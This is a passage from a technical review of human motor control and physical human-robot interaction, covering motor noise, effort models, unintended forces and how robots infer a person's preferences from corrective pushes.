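In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed that people choose the movement whose end point varies least, given signal-dependent noise. According to Jones and colleagues, this theory accurately predicts Fitts's law. Hamilton and colleagues write that it also predicts nearly straight reaches in which the hand speeds up and slows down smoothly, as real hands do.

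The movement is smooth because the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to force. The variance is then proportional to the square of force, so two moments at 5 newtons add half as much variance as one at 10, and spreading the force out makes the movement more accurate. If the standard deviation grew only with the square root of force, both options would add the same variance, and spreading the force out would not improve accuracy. Jones and colleagues report that the most accurate strategy would then be full force in one direction followed by full force in the other, which is not how people reach.

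This is a good reason to take signal-dependent noise seriously, but it is indirect evidence. Nagamori and colleagues object that modellers choose the amount of noise to fit the movements they want to explain, and other theories, such as the theory that people avoid jerky movements, also predict smooth reaches. The speed-accuracy trade-off itself is better supported, and it applies to corrections. A quick shove is a less precise indication of what the person wants than a slow push over the same distance, and someone correcting a moving arm may have to hurry because the mug will soon be past the laptop.

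### Planning, execution and delay

Variability can enter before or after the nervous system forms a command. *Planning noise* is variation in the command. Someone may intend the same correction twice but prepare a slightly different push each time, perhaps because they misremember how strongly the robot resists. *Execution noise* is variation in how the body carries out the command, including the irregular firing of motor units. The slow fluctuations that Nagamori and colleagues describe are harder to classify, because they occur in the command while the person is already pushing.

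Planning noise is harder to separate from random choice than execution noise is, because in both cases the person sets out to make a push other than the best one. But the Boltzmann model predicts that bad choices become rarer when more reward is at stake, and badly prepared pushes may not.

The senses are noisy as well. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) models perception and action separately. The errors in each can grow with the size of what the person senses or does. For perception, this is Weber's law. A person who thinks the mug is 20 centimetres too high will typically be wrong by twice as many centimetres as one who thinks it is 10 centimetres too high.

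People can correct many of these errors during the movement, but only after a delay. Todorov and Jordan's *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* uses a 50-millisecond delay in its simulations. A robot arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels a centimetre in that time, so the person is always reacting to where the arm was. If the arm slows down or turns, the person will briefly push in a way that suited its earlier motion. A robot that matches each push to its own position at that moment may then link the push to the wrong part of its path.

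### Errors people leave alone

People don't correct every error they notice. Todorov and Jordan's *minimal intervention principle* holds that the best controller corrects a deviation only if it interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort without any benefit, and the extra command adds noise. If noise pushes a movement in all directions and the person corrects only the errors that affect the task, errors will build up in the directions that don't affect it.

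In one of Todorov and Jordan's simulations, two objects started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. They always stopped close together, but the meeting point varied a lot between attempts. In a version where only the midpoint between the objects mattered, the midpoint varied little and the distance between them varied a lot, although the noise worked in the same way. In another simulation, an object had to pass through two intermediate targets on its way to a third. Its path varied least at the targets, and making one of them smaller reduced the variation there.

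A companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), develops the broader theory that the nervous system uses feedback to do the task as well as possible despite noise. Todorov and Jordan report that people's movements in its experiment with intermediate targets closely matched the prediction.

Suppose the mug slips 2 centimetres sideways while a person pushes it down. If they don't care about its sideways position, they will probably leave it there. A robot that learns from the bent path may treat the slip as deliberate and adjust a weight on, say, distance from the laptop. The principle therefore predicts that unintended learning will mostly affect features the person doesn't care about. This limits the immediate harm, but the robot may keep the wrong weight and use it later, when distance from the laptop does matter.

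### What scatter can reveal

The Boltzmann model also predicts large scatter in directions where people don't care about accuracy. In the one-dimensional example, the variance of a push was 1/(2β(w+c)), where w is the weight on being off target and c the weight on effort. If w is three times c vertically and zero sideways, the sideways variance is four times the vertical variance. A motor-control model would produce much the same pattern, because the person would correct vertical errors and ignore sideways ones. Finding that people's pushes scatter most where accuracy matters least would therefore be good evidence that people respond to the task, but it wouldn't favour either model.

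How the scatter changes with force is more informative. In the Boltzmann example, a nudge and a shove have the same variance in centimetres. With signal-dependent noise, the shove should vary more, even if the person cares just as much about where the mug ends up. In directions where nothing is at stake, such as sideways, scatter should also shrink when the person pushes gently if it comes from motor noise, but not if it comes from random choice.

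The effect could be hard to detect. Suppose random choice alone gives pushes a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and motor noise adds a standard deviation of 3% of the push's length. The combined standard deviation is then about 1.03 centimetres for an 8-centimetre push and 1.23 centimetres for a 24-centimetre push. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require roughly 240 pushes of each length. If noise during a push is much larger than noise in a steady force, far fewer pushes would be needed.

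Scatter that grows with force isn't conclusive evidence of motor noise. Weber's law predicts more scatter in long pushes because people misjudge long distances by more. A Boltzmann model could also produce this pattern if its designer spread probability evenly over percentage changes in force rather than over changes in newtons.

Comparing muscles avoids both problems. Whether a person pushes the robot with a thumb or the whole arm, the same force produces the same robot motion and joint torques, so the standard Boltzmann model predicts the same scatter. The results of Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the thumb would be less steady. A difference in scatter would show that reward and joint torque can't account for all of the variability, but it wouldn't show that motor noise accounts for all the rest.

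### From a splinted thumb to a moving robot

Most of these measurements come from people holding a steady force with one joint while straps or splints kept the rest of the arm still. Pushing a robot involves many joints, and the force changes as the robot yields and resists. Jones and colleagues note that noise might grow differently with force when several muscles work together. Reaching studies involve movement, but the hand is usually free, with nothing to push back against it or steady it.

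*Motor Unit Behaviour in the Biceps Brachii*, a preliminary study, comes a little closer, because its participants had to follow a changing force. The estimated fluctuations in the shared drive to the motor units, relative to the average drive, were about as large at 30% of maximum force as at 10%, which fits proportional noise. The fluctuations were larger when people used both arms at once, as they might with a heavy robot. But these estimates describe nerve signals, and force itself could behave differently.

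*Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control for Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Kille, Leibold and colleagues, 2024) uses signal-dependent noise to model a person and a machine moving the same object. Its controller can make the end point more accurate without suppressing the person's harmless variability. So far this has been shown only in simulation, assuming that the person's cost function and noise stay the same when the machine joins in.

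An experiment with a robotic device gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In *Human Impedance Modulation to Improve Visuo-Haptic Perception* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024), people followed a moving target by bending their wrists while the device also applied force. They tensed opposing wrist muscles less when the target was blurry. When they could see it clearly, they tensed them more as the device's force became more erratic. Tensing opposing muscles stiffens the wrist, which changes how far a given error in force moves it. So even if the percentage of noise in a person's force stayed the same, the scatter in their corrections could change when the robot moved less smoothly or the mug became harder to see.

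## What pushing costs the person

A person who wants the mug 12 centimetres lower may stop pushing at 8 because the rest isn't worth the exertion. To infer the intended 12 centimetres, a robot needs to estimate how burdensome the person finds the exertion. In *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, Morel, Ulbrich and Gail (2017) define physical effort as the subjective cost of an action, excluding the risk of failing and the wait for a reward. No instrument measures this subjective cost, so researchers rely on substitutes.

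| Measure of effort | Where it comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Squared torque at the robot's joints | The robot's own sensors | The person's posture, reach and tiredness |
| Squared torque at the person's joints | The force at the hand and the posture of the arm | Opposing muscles that tense against each other |
| Torque change at the person's joints | How quickly those torques rise and fall | The strain of a steady hold |
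| Mechanical work | Joint torque multiplied by joint speed | The strain of a steady hold |
| Muscle activation | How strongly the nervous system drives each muscle | Differences in how much energy muscles use |
| Metabolic energy | Usually the oxygen a person uses | How unpleasant the exertion feels |
| Time | A clock | How hard the person pushes |

The measures differ most when nothing moves. Someone who holds the mug down against a springy robot does no mechanical work, because work requires movement, but their muscles use energy the whole time. Someone who stiffens their arm to steady the robot may exert no net force, because the torques of the opposing muscles cancel. The robot's sensors then register nothing, although the person's muscles are using energy. According to *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011), people tense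 opposing muscles more when they have to point more accurately in the same time.

### The same push from a different posture

The standard robot-learning model penalises squared torque at the robot's joints, which is convenient because the robot can measure it. But the person's effort depends on how their own arm is bent.

Take a human arm that measures 30 centimetres from shoulder to elbow and 30 from elbow to hand, and ignore its weight for now. The torque at a joint is the force multiplied by the distance from the joint to the line along which the force acts. If the upper arm hangs down and the forearm points forward, the hand is 0.3 metres in front of both joints and 0.3 metres below the shoulder. The torques the person has to produce are then

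$$\begin{pmatrix}\tau_{\text{shoulder}}\\ \tau_{\text{elbow}}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.3 & 0.3\\ 0 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}F_{\text{forward}}\\ F_{\text{up}}\end{pmatrix}$$

Pushing straight down with 10 newtons takes 3 newton-metres at each joint, ignoring signs, so the sum of the squared torques is 18. Pushing forward with 10 newtons takes 3 newton-metres at the shoulder and none at the elbow, so the sum is 9.

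Now suppose the person reaches out with a straight arm at shoulder height. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.6\\ 0 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The same downward push takes 6 newton-metres at the shoulder and 3 at the elbow, so the sum of squared torques rises from 18 to 45. A forward push now scores zero on this measure, because the force runs straight along the bones. If the person pushes on the same point of the robot in both cases, the robot's joint torques and effort penalty don't change.

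These matrices also determine how strong the arm is in each direction. If each joint could produce at most 45 newton-metres (a made-up limit), the person could push down with 150 newtons when the elbow is bent but only 75 when the arm is fully extended.

With the elbow bent, the person can also push down with less effort by pushing forward at the same time. Adding 10 newtons forward to the 10 newtons down eliminates the shoulder torque and reduces the sum of squared torques from 18 to 9. This gives people a reason to push diagonally even if they don't care how far forward the mug is, and a robot could mistake the forward part of the push for a preference.

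Gravity makes the effort of pushing more uneven across directions. A person can push down by relaxing and letting their arm rest on the robot, which may be easier than holding the arm in the air. To push up, they have to lift their arm as well as push the robot.

Experiments confirm that effort depends on direction. Morel and colleagues had people move a handle against a resisting force and found that moving it away from the middle of the body felt harder than moving it inwards, by the equivalent of about 1 to 1.5 newtons of extra resistance. Inertia also matters. Shadmehr, Huang and Ahmed (2016), in *A Representation of Effort in Decision-Making and Motor Control*, calculate that in one common posture the arm behaves as if it were three times heavier when the hand moves along the forearm than across it. In an earlier experiment that they reanalyse, people reached at up to about 55 centimetres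 per second in the light directions and about 35 in the heavy ones. When people could choose any direction, they tended to choose the light ones.

Pushing takes more effort as a person tires. Berret and colleagues cite an experiment on fast elbow movements in which tired people balanced accuracy and saving energy differently. The robot's sensors may give the same reading for a person's first push and their twentieth, even if the twentieth is much harder for the person. A formula that uses only the current force can't represent this difference, which depends on how much the person has already done.

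### How effort grows with force and time

The standard model also assumes that effort grows with the square of the force. Morel and colleagues tested this by having participants try two reaches against different forces in each trial, then repeat whichever had felt easier. The researchers adjusted one of the forces until the two reaches felt equally hard.

They then compared two reaches in a row with a single reach against a stronger force. If two identical reaches take twice as much effort as one, the single force that feels equal to the pair shows how effort grows with force. For a pair of reaches against 5 newtons, the matching single force is 10 newtons if effort is proportional to force, and about 7.1 newtons if effort grows with the square of force. The squared version fitted the choices best, which gives some support to the usual penalty.

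But people also seemed to compare the logarithms of the costs, so the ratio between two costs mattered and the difference didn't. This is a problem for a Boltzmann model with a squared penalty, in which the choice between 10 and 20 newtons is far more predictable than the choice between 1 and 2, because the squares differ by 300 in the first case and by 3 in the second. If people compare logarithms, both choices should be equally predictable, because the ratio is the same.

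Shadmehr and colleagues argue for metabolic energy instead. They measured how much energy people used while reaching and fitted this formula:

$$E = a\,m\,T + \frac{b\,m\,d^{\,i}}{T^{\,j-1}}$$

Here m is the effective mass of the arm, d the distance, T the duration, and a, b, i and j are constants. The first term is energy use that grows with time, and the second is the extra energy needed to move fast. Together they give each reach a speed that uses the least energy. With the fitted constants, a 10-centimetre reach uses the least energy when it takes about 0.9 seconds. Squared force has no such minimum, because its total over a movement is proportional to 1/T³, so doubling the duration always cuts the total to one eighth.

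People also move faster when more is at stake, so Shadmehr and colleagues combine energy with a reward α and discount both over time:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\alpha - E}{1+\gamma T}$$

A larger reward makes the best movement faster, but so does a larger γ, which represents impatience. A quick correction could therefore come from someone who cares a lot about the mug or from someone in a hurry.

The discount also helps explain a finding about holding a steady force. In a 2004 experiment by Konrad Körding and colleagues, people compared forces that they had held for different lengths of time. Beyond about half a second, holding the same force for longer hardly seemed to add effort, even though the energy needed grows roughly in proportion to force multiplied by time. Dividing by 1 + γT makes the modelled effort level off in a similar way. If γ is 1 per second, holding a force for two seconds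 instead of one raises the modelled effort by a third, whereas a running total of squared force would double. The levelling off can't last, because holding a shopping bag at arm's length for a minute does get harder.

Morel and colleagues found that reaches felt harder when they lasted longer. A reach lasting 1.3 to 2 seconds against 5 newtons felt about as hard as one lasting under 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons. But felt effort grew less than proportionally with duration, and distance made no clear difference when the duration stayed the same. They conclude that metabolic cost can't easily explain how people choose.

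Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* found that people on average valued effort at its metabolic cost, but as many overvalued it as undervalued it. *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making* found that the time a movement took affected people's decisions more clearly than the energy it used. *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* found that energy could explain why people slowed down with a weight on the hand, but their actual speed made sense only if they also cared about accuracy. Cos (2017) notes in *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making* that the field lacks a general account of how people perceive effort.

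People don't always find the movement that takes the least effort. Shadmehr and colleagues mention studies in which people kept reaching in a straight line when a curved path would have taken less force, and in which walkers wearing a powered frame kept a tiring step rate until someone coached them to try others. A person who has never used a robot may push it awkwardly because they haven't found a better way.

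So the square in the usual penalty is defensible. The larger problem is that the penalty squares the torques of the robot's arm instead of the person's.

### What people minimise when they reach

People's choices between two reaches show which movements feel hard. Researchers can also use *inverse optimal control* to work backwards from an observed movement to the costs that would make it the best one available.

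Berret and colleagues asked 20 people to close their eyes and quickly touch a tall vertical bar in front of them, at any height they liked. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures. The choice of height makes the experiment informative because different costs often predict nearly the same path to a single point, but different touch points on a bar. A computer program calculated the best movement under mixtures of eight costs from earlier research, adjusting the mixture until the calculated movements resembled the real ones.

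For 15 of the 20 people, the best mixture was mainly mechanical work and joint smoothness, meaning that the joints speed up and slow down gently. On average, these made up about 40% and 35% of the total cost. The fitted paths were off by 1.7 to 6.5 centimetres, depending on the person. When the researchers tested each cost alone, squared torque at the person's joints did worst, because it predicted movements that relied far too much on gravity. With a cost on the commands to the muscles, the predicted height at which people touched the bar was off by up to 23 centimetres. With joint smoothness alone it was off by only about 5 centimetres, and with a fixed mixture of work and smoothness by about 8, but the mixture predicted the curve of the path much better.

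Two later papers reanalyse the same recordings. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two of the participants, and *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 15. Their method uses the Boltzmann form, with costs from motor control in place of features of the mug. A robot designer can therefore keep the Boltzmann form while using a better measure of effort.

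Both papers let the weights on the costs change during a movement. The 2025 paper compared one fixed set of weights with sets that changed over six or eight phases, and measured the average error in the predicted joint angles:

| Test | One set | Six phases | Eight phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements used for fitting | 10.4° | 6.4° | 5.6° |
| New movements by the same person | 10.9° | 7.7° | 7.0° |
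| Movements by the other person | 11.5° | 7.9° | 8.2° |

Extra weights almost always improve the fit to the movements used for fitting, so the other two rows matter more. They suggest that changing weights capture something real, although the data come from only two people, and that six phases are about as good as eight.

The 2026 paper fitted one set of weights, which changed during the reach, to all 15 people and all five postures. Mehrdad and colleagues report that this reduced the error by 27% compared with fixed weights from the older method, but the errors they list for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, compared with 15.7 for the fixed weights, a reduction of 20%. The weights could change every two samples. At the original 100 samples per second, a 0.7-second reach would have about 35 phases with seven weights each, so the model could fit many details that have little to do with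 what people care about.

The papers also disagree with Berret and colleagues about the costs. In both papers, joint smoothness dominates, especially at the start and end of the reach, and energy hardly matters. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the older fits were too inaccurate to tell one mixture from another. In a separate experiment, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* also found little support for energy as the main cost. Energy alone gave an average error of 15.5 centimetres, compared with 6.2 for a cost based on the motion alone and 5.5 for a mixture. The last two did not differ significantly.

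Smoothness gets substantial weight throughout, and squared joint torque never gets the most. Using the fitted weights unchanged in a model of pushes would be a mistake, because they come from people moving an arm freely through the air. Someone leaning on a robot barely accelerates their joints, so a penalty on acceleration would be close to zero even for a very hard push.

### Simulated arms that stop short

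In biomechanical simulations, researchers start by choosing a reward function, then train a simulated arm to maximise it and check whether the arm moves like a person's. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 controllers, mostly for a 26-muscle arm that had to press coloured buttons, point at targets or follow them. The reward had up to three parts: a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for distance from the target and a penalty for effort.

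They tried four effort penalties. One used only squared muscle commands. Two others added either rapid changes in joint torque or joint acceleration, and the fourth combined muscle commands, jerkiness and mechanical work. None of them turned out to be necessary. With the bonus and the distance penalty, the arm pressed the buttons almost every time, although with some versions of the distance penalty it hit the red one with the back of its finger. Selder and colleagues recommend leaving effort out at first and adding it if the arm trembles or moves erratically. They had reached much the same conclusion with 60 controllers and the button task alone in an earlier paper, *What Makes a Model Breathe?*

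A natural-looking movement is weak evidence about effort, since an arm can produce one with no effort penalty. This doesn't mean that people ignore effort, because the researchers judged how natural the movements looked mainly by watching videos and didn't compare them with recordings of people.

The failures are more useful for interpreting pushes. When the effort penalty was too large, the arm stopped short. With a penalty on squared muscle commands, it bent and rose towards the buttons but stopped below them. With the combined penalty, it reached only the lower buttons, and with the penalty on torque changes, it didn't move. Someone who saw only where the finger stopped might conclude that the arm was supposed to point just below the button. The researchers knew it was supposed to reach the button because they had written the reward.

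### Satisfied, or unwilling to pay

When a person stops pushing, a robot that doesn't know the reward may not be able to tell why. The person may have stopped because the mug is where they want it, because going further would take too much effort, or because their arm is at full stretch and can't push harder. The force and the final position may be the same in all three cases. If the person could push further without effort, they would leave the mug alone in the first case but lower it further in the other two.

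Not pushing is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose again that the person wants the mug 12 centimetres lower, with a weight of 2 on being off target and 1 on effort, and that the robot adopts each new height as its plan. The first push lowers the mug by 8 centimetres. The second covers two thirds of the remaining 4, which leaves the mug about 1.3 centimetres too high. A third push would improve the person's total by about 2.4 units. If merely reaching out to the robot worsens that total by 3 units, the person will not push again, and the robot will get no sign that the mug is still too high.

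The robot's model of the person must therefore include effort to explain why people stop pushing where they do, but the robot's own goals need not include it. The person stopped at 8 centimetres because pushing further took effort. Once the robot infers that they want 12, its motors can lower the mug the remaining 4. A robot with seven joints also has no reason to copy a person's preference for moving their elbow smoothly.

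The case is different when the person's arm has to make the movement too. In *Planning Human-Robot Co-manipulation*, Haninger and Peternel (2024) plan the motion of a robot that moves an object together with a person. Their planner rewards reaching the goal soon and penalises squared torque at the human's joints. The torque penalty is sensible because a path that is awkward for the person makes the shared task harder. They add that robots working alone don't need to follow the principles of human movement.

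A designer may still want the robot to spare people effort, and can do this well by, for example, making the arm softer or having the robot learn more from each push. But a robot whose goal is to keep the person's measured effort low could also achieve it by staying out of reach, where nobody can correct it.

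## Forces the person did not intend

A person may push less than they want to because pushing takes effort. A robot's sensors also pick up forces that the person never chose to apply. When someone takes hold of a robot arm to move a mug sideways, some of the weight of their own arm rests on the robot, and their muscles and joints resist as the robot carries their hand along. The robot measures the sum of these forces and the intended push. Many of the unintended forces point the same way every time, so unlike random motor noise, they don't average out over repeated pushes.

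### What ends up in the measurement

An arm resists being moved even when its owner is relaxed. *Humans modulate arm stiffness to facilitate motor communication* defines this mechanical impedance as the causal relationship between movement and force, with stiffness as its spring-like component. Damping and inertia make up the rest of *limb impedance*, so in one direction the resistance is roughly

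$$F = kx + bv + ma$$

Here x is how far the robot has carried the hand from where the arm would settle by itself, v is the hand's speed and a is its acceleration, while k, b and m are the stiffness, damping and mass of the person's arm. With made-up values of 100 newtons per metre, 10 newton-seconds per metre and 2 kilograms, a robot that has carried the hand 2 centimetres, is moving at 20 centimetres per second and is accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared meets a resistance of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 newtons. If the robot is lowering the mug, this force points upwards. The person may only have wanted the mug further to the left, but a robot that treats the whole force as an instruction will also infer that they want it higher.

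The arm's weight acts in the opposite direction. A human arm weighs about 3 kilograms, so someone who rests a tenth of that weight on the robot presses down with about 3 newtons.

Some of the measured force doesn't come from the person. Many robots have no force sensor at the wrist, so they measure the torque at each joint, subtract the torque their model predicts for gravity and motion, and attribute the rest to outside contact. Any error in the model then looks like a push. If the model leaves out 300 grams of coffee, the robot will register a downward push of about 3 newtons for the whole trip. If it underestimates friction, the robot will behave as though someone were holding it back. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (Tuma, Monetti and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of estimate to help people move a robot by hand, but its main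 controller ignores the vertical part of the estimated force because of errors in the gravity model. A robot that ignored vertical force while carrying the mug would miss the downward push it was supposed to learn from.

Forces of a few newtons seem normal even when there is nothing to correct. In *NeglectARm3D*, healthy adults who reached for targets while holding a robot exerted an average of 5 newtons on it. When the robot led the movement at the same average speed, they exerted 2.6 newtons.

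Even a well-aimed downward push can tilt the mug, because the joints that lower a robot's wrist usually change its angle too.

### Robots that move at an unnatural speed

When people trace a curve, they slow down in the bends and speed up on the straighter stretches. The pattern is regular enough for researchers to describe it with a power law:

$$v = K r^{1/3}$$

The hand's speed around a bend is v = Kr^(1/3), where r is the radius of the bend and K sets the overall pace. A bend with eight times the radius therefore doubles the speed. Robots often move at a constant speed instead.

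In *Velocity-Curvature Patterns Limit Human–Robot Physical Interaction* (Maurice, Huber and colleagues, 2018), participants held the end of a robot arm and had to follow it as it traced an ellipse with either the natural speed profile or an unnatural one. They exerted more unwanted force when the robot broke the power law. Practice reduced this force slightly and a visual display of it helped, but neither eliminated it. Dagmar Sternad, one of the researchers, said in Northeastern University's *Making moves* (2017) that people resisted a constant-speed robot wherever it went too fast or too slow for them.

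The 2018 experiment didn't control how tightly people held the handle, so some of the improvement could have come from a looser grip. In *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026) fixed this in two experiments with 59 people by adding a buzzer that sounded when the grip weakened. Their robot kept almost rigidly to its path, and participants had to follow it without pushing or dragging. It moved with the natural speed profile, at a constant speed, or with an exaggerated profile that slowed even more in the bends.

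People still exerted forces, typically of 1 to 2 newtons, and even the natural profile didn't eliminate them. With the other two profiles, they tended to drag on the robot where it moved faster than the natural profile and push it along where it moved slower. Each person's forces followed much the same pattern on every lap, but the pattern differed between people. This regularity is a problem for reward inference, because someone who drags on the arm at every bend will seem to have a consistent preference.

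Inertia accounts for part of the effect. The ellipse was 30 centimetres long and 10 wide, and each lap took three seconds. At the tightest bends, a free 3-kilogram mass would pull outwards with about 9 newtons at constant speed and about 2 with the natural profile. These figures are only a rough guide to a real arm, which hangs from a shoulder. In a small additional test, Edraki and colleagues compared a 3-kilogram mass on the robot with two people who either followed the robot actively or let it drag their arm. Active following produced smaller forces. With the natural profile, these forces no longer clearly resembled those of the mass, but with the other two profiles they still did. People apparently cancel much of their arm's inertia when the robot moves as they would, and less when it doesn't.

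The researchers also reversed the direction of the ellipse. This made little difference, so they concluded that the mechanics of the arm matter less than how people control it. That conclusion may be too strong. A simple mass would also produce forces of the same size in either direction, so the reversal can't rule out inertia.

In the second experiment, people practised for about an hour a day over three days. Forces on the unnatural profiles fell for those who could see a cursor that turned red when they pushed too hard, but not significantly for the others. Insensitivity to force probably isn't the reason, since Edraki and colleagues cite evidence that people can detect changes as small as 0.04 newtons. Someone correcting a robot at home is unlikely to have this kind of visual feedback.

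These participants were trying to exert no force, whereas a person correcting a robot usually has to keep pushing while it moves, which is also difficult. In *Dynamic Primitives Limit Human Force Regulation During Motion* (West, Hermus and colleagues, 2022), people asked to apply a constant force along the path of a moving robot also exerted forces they didn't intend. A person who holds the mug down with what feels like a steady push may therefore push harder in some parts of the path without caring more about height there.

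A force of one or two newtons would move a springy arm, like the one Xu and colleagues used, only a millimetre or two. But Losey and colleagues' learning rule changes the weights at every timestep, so the effect of a small force can add up if the person keeps a hand on the arm. The designer could make the robot ignore forces below some threshold, but it would then ignore gentle corrections too.

### How the robot's response changes the force

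The force a person applies also depends on how the robot responds to it. In *A Unified Dynamic Force Guidance Framework for Performance-Optimized Kinesthetic Teaching* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten people used a handle to guide a robot arm along a rail, three times with each of three responses. With the simplest response, the arm behaved like a 16-kilogram mass moving through a thick fluid, so keeping it at 4 centimetres per second took about 5 newtons. With the second, the arm became much harder to move towards postures in which it loses some of its ability to move. With the third, the arm also actively pushed away from those postures.

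| Robot's response | Average peak force | Length of recorded path | Time to replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resistance | 4.76 N | 420 mm | 7.66 s |
| Extra resistance near bad postures | 8.83 N | 436 mm | 7.00 s |
| Extra resistance and an active push | 6.96 N | 445 mm | 6.87 s |

The rail was the same each time, so the task doesn't explain why people pushed almost twice as hard in one condition as in another. A robot that bends its path in proportion to the force would have bent it almost twice as far at the peak. The robot's resistance and active push also made the recorded paths longer. That suited the study's purpose, because the robot could replay those paths faster. But if the robot had used the same recordings to infer what people wanted, it would have learned partly from its own behaviour.

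Tuma and colleagues instead tried to make the robot easier to move. With standard hand-guiding, the person has to overcome the robot's inertia, whereas their controller drives the tool in the direction of the estimated force. They tested two versions of it against standard hand-guiding and another existing method. Sixteen people traced a rectangle with a pen, then moved the pen between two boxes 60 centimetres apart in time with a metronome.

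The researchers calculated the mechanical energy each person put into the robot with each controller and divided it by that person's total across all four, so an average share would be 25%. In the metronome task, the shares were 23.0% and 22.8% for the two new versions and 27.3% for standard hand-guiding. In the rectangle-tracing task, they were 24.2% for both new versions and 25.4% for the standard one. People also clearly preferred the new versions for the fast task but not for the precise one. Neither the raw energy in joules nor the number of missed metronome beats differed significantly between controllers. The study is decent evidence that assistance saves effort in fast movements, but it doesn't establish that assistance improves the demonstrations.

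Removing the contact altogether has other drawbacks. Johannsmeier and Narang describe a comparison by Dall'Alba and Boriero in which 20 people programmed an industrial robot either by hand or with a gamepad. Programming with the gamepad produced shorter paths and lower forces but took longer.

### What guided demonstrations record

In kinesthetic teaching, unintended forces end up in the movement that the robot stores. Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, studied this with 34 students who had no robotics experience. The students moved the seven-jointed right arm of a humanoid robot called Simon to teach it practical tasks, such as stacking a block or closing a box, and gestures, such as a salute. Simon either recorded the whole movement or recorded only *keyframes*, the poses at which the student said "Record frame", and filled in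 the movement between them.

Recording the whole movement worked better than keyframes for the practical tasks. Sixteen of the 34 students fully succeeded with it, compared with nine using keyframes, and demonstrations averaged 19 seconds instead of 34. For the gestures, two animation experts rated the keyframe versions closer to perfect. Akgun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of moving the robot's arm smoothly, and they note that keyframes are unaffected by "noisy and unintended motions" between them. Students also practised more before a full recording, perhaps because it would capture every wobble.

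Keyframes avoid the wobbles without a model of the person's arm, because the person chooses which poses to record. But people can leave out poses that matter. Students often forgot to record the ones that took the robot's arm around an obstacle, and the arm then hit it.

In another condition, which was closer to a correction, twenty-two of the students edited the keyframes of a skill that narrowly failed, for example because the fingertip missed its target by a few centimetres. Fourteen succeeded, compared with ten when they edited a skill they had taught themselves. This condition always came last, so practice may explain the difference.

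There is also some evidence that guiding a robot changes what people try to do. *Characterizing Input Methods* (2019) cites work by Muxfeldt and colleagues suggesting that people's strategies for assembling parts look distorted when researchers extract them from kinesthetic teaching rather than more natural methods. If so, cleaning up the recorded movement wouldn't recover how the person would have done the task without the robot.

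### Learning about one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues deal with side effects by changing the learning rule. Their standard rule, "all-at-once", adjusts the weight of every feature that the push changed. The restricted version, "one-at-a-time", assumes that the person is trying to change only one feature at a time.

The robot first has to guess which one. Write ΔΦ for the difference in features between the bent path and the planned one. For each feature i, the robot could also calculate J_i, the direction in which the features of its best path would change if the weight on feature i changed. The model of the person is then

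$$P(\Delta\Phi \mid i) \;\propto\; e^{\,|J_i \cdot \Delta\Phi|}$$

This has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, but it describes which feature the person had in mind. The more closely the observed change lines up with J_i, the more likely it is that the person meant feature i. J_i takes too long to calculate while someone is pushing, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then finds the feature that changed most, updates its weight as usual and leaves the other weights unchanged.

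In the earlier example, a push raised closeness to the table by 0.2, and the weight on closeness rose by 0.4. If the push also raises tilt by 0.05, the standard rule adds 0.1 to the weight on tilt, and the restricted rule does not change it. Which weight the restricted rule updates depends on how the designer scales the features. If tilt were measured in units five times smaller, it would have risen by 0.25, more than closeness did, and the rule would have updated the weight on tilt instead. Losey and colleagues normalise their features to have the same sensitivity.

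They first tested the restricted rule in a simulation with a point robot carrying coffee across a plane. The simulated person wanted the coffee closer to the table and gave no weight to its distance from their body. When this person made perfect corrections, the standard and restricted rules behaved identically. The researchers then added random errors and a tendency to pull the robot towards the body. Over 100 simulations, the person had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 timesteps with the standard rule and 3.56 with the restricted one, about a third less. With the standard rule, the robot wrongly learned early that distance from the person mattered, and the person had to undo this with later corrections. The simulation combined random errors with a steady pull, so it can't show how much the restricted rule helps with either one alone.

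Twelve people then tried both rules on a real seven-jointed arm. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high above the table but held it at the right angle. In the other, both the height and the angle were wrong. With the restricted rule, the robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often, for both height and angle, in both tasks. When both features needed correcting, the restricted rule also brought the final weights closer to the right ones.

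When only the height was wrong, the restricted rule protected the cup's angle better, but the robot ended up with a significantly worse height. Losey and colleagues found this surprising. One possible explanation is that whenever a push changed the angle more than the height, the rule gave the whole update to the angle, so the robot learned nothing about height from that push.

Participants thought the restricted robot was less likely to learn the wrong thing, but they felt no more successful at teaching the task. They also didn't use less force or push for less time, although the simulation suggested they might. They knew which rule the robot was using because the researchers had explained the difference to reduce learning effects during the experiment. No one was told how to push, but some people may have tried harder to change one thing at a time. Cleaner pushes could therefore explain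 part of the fall in wrong updates.

### A steady pull towards the body

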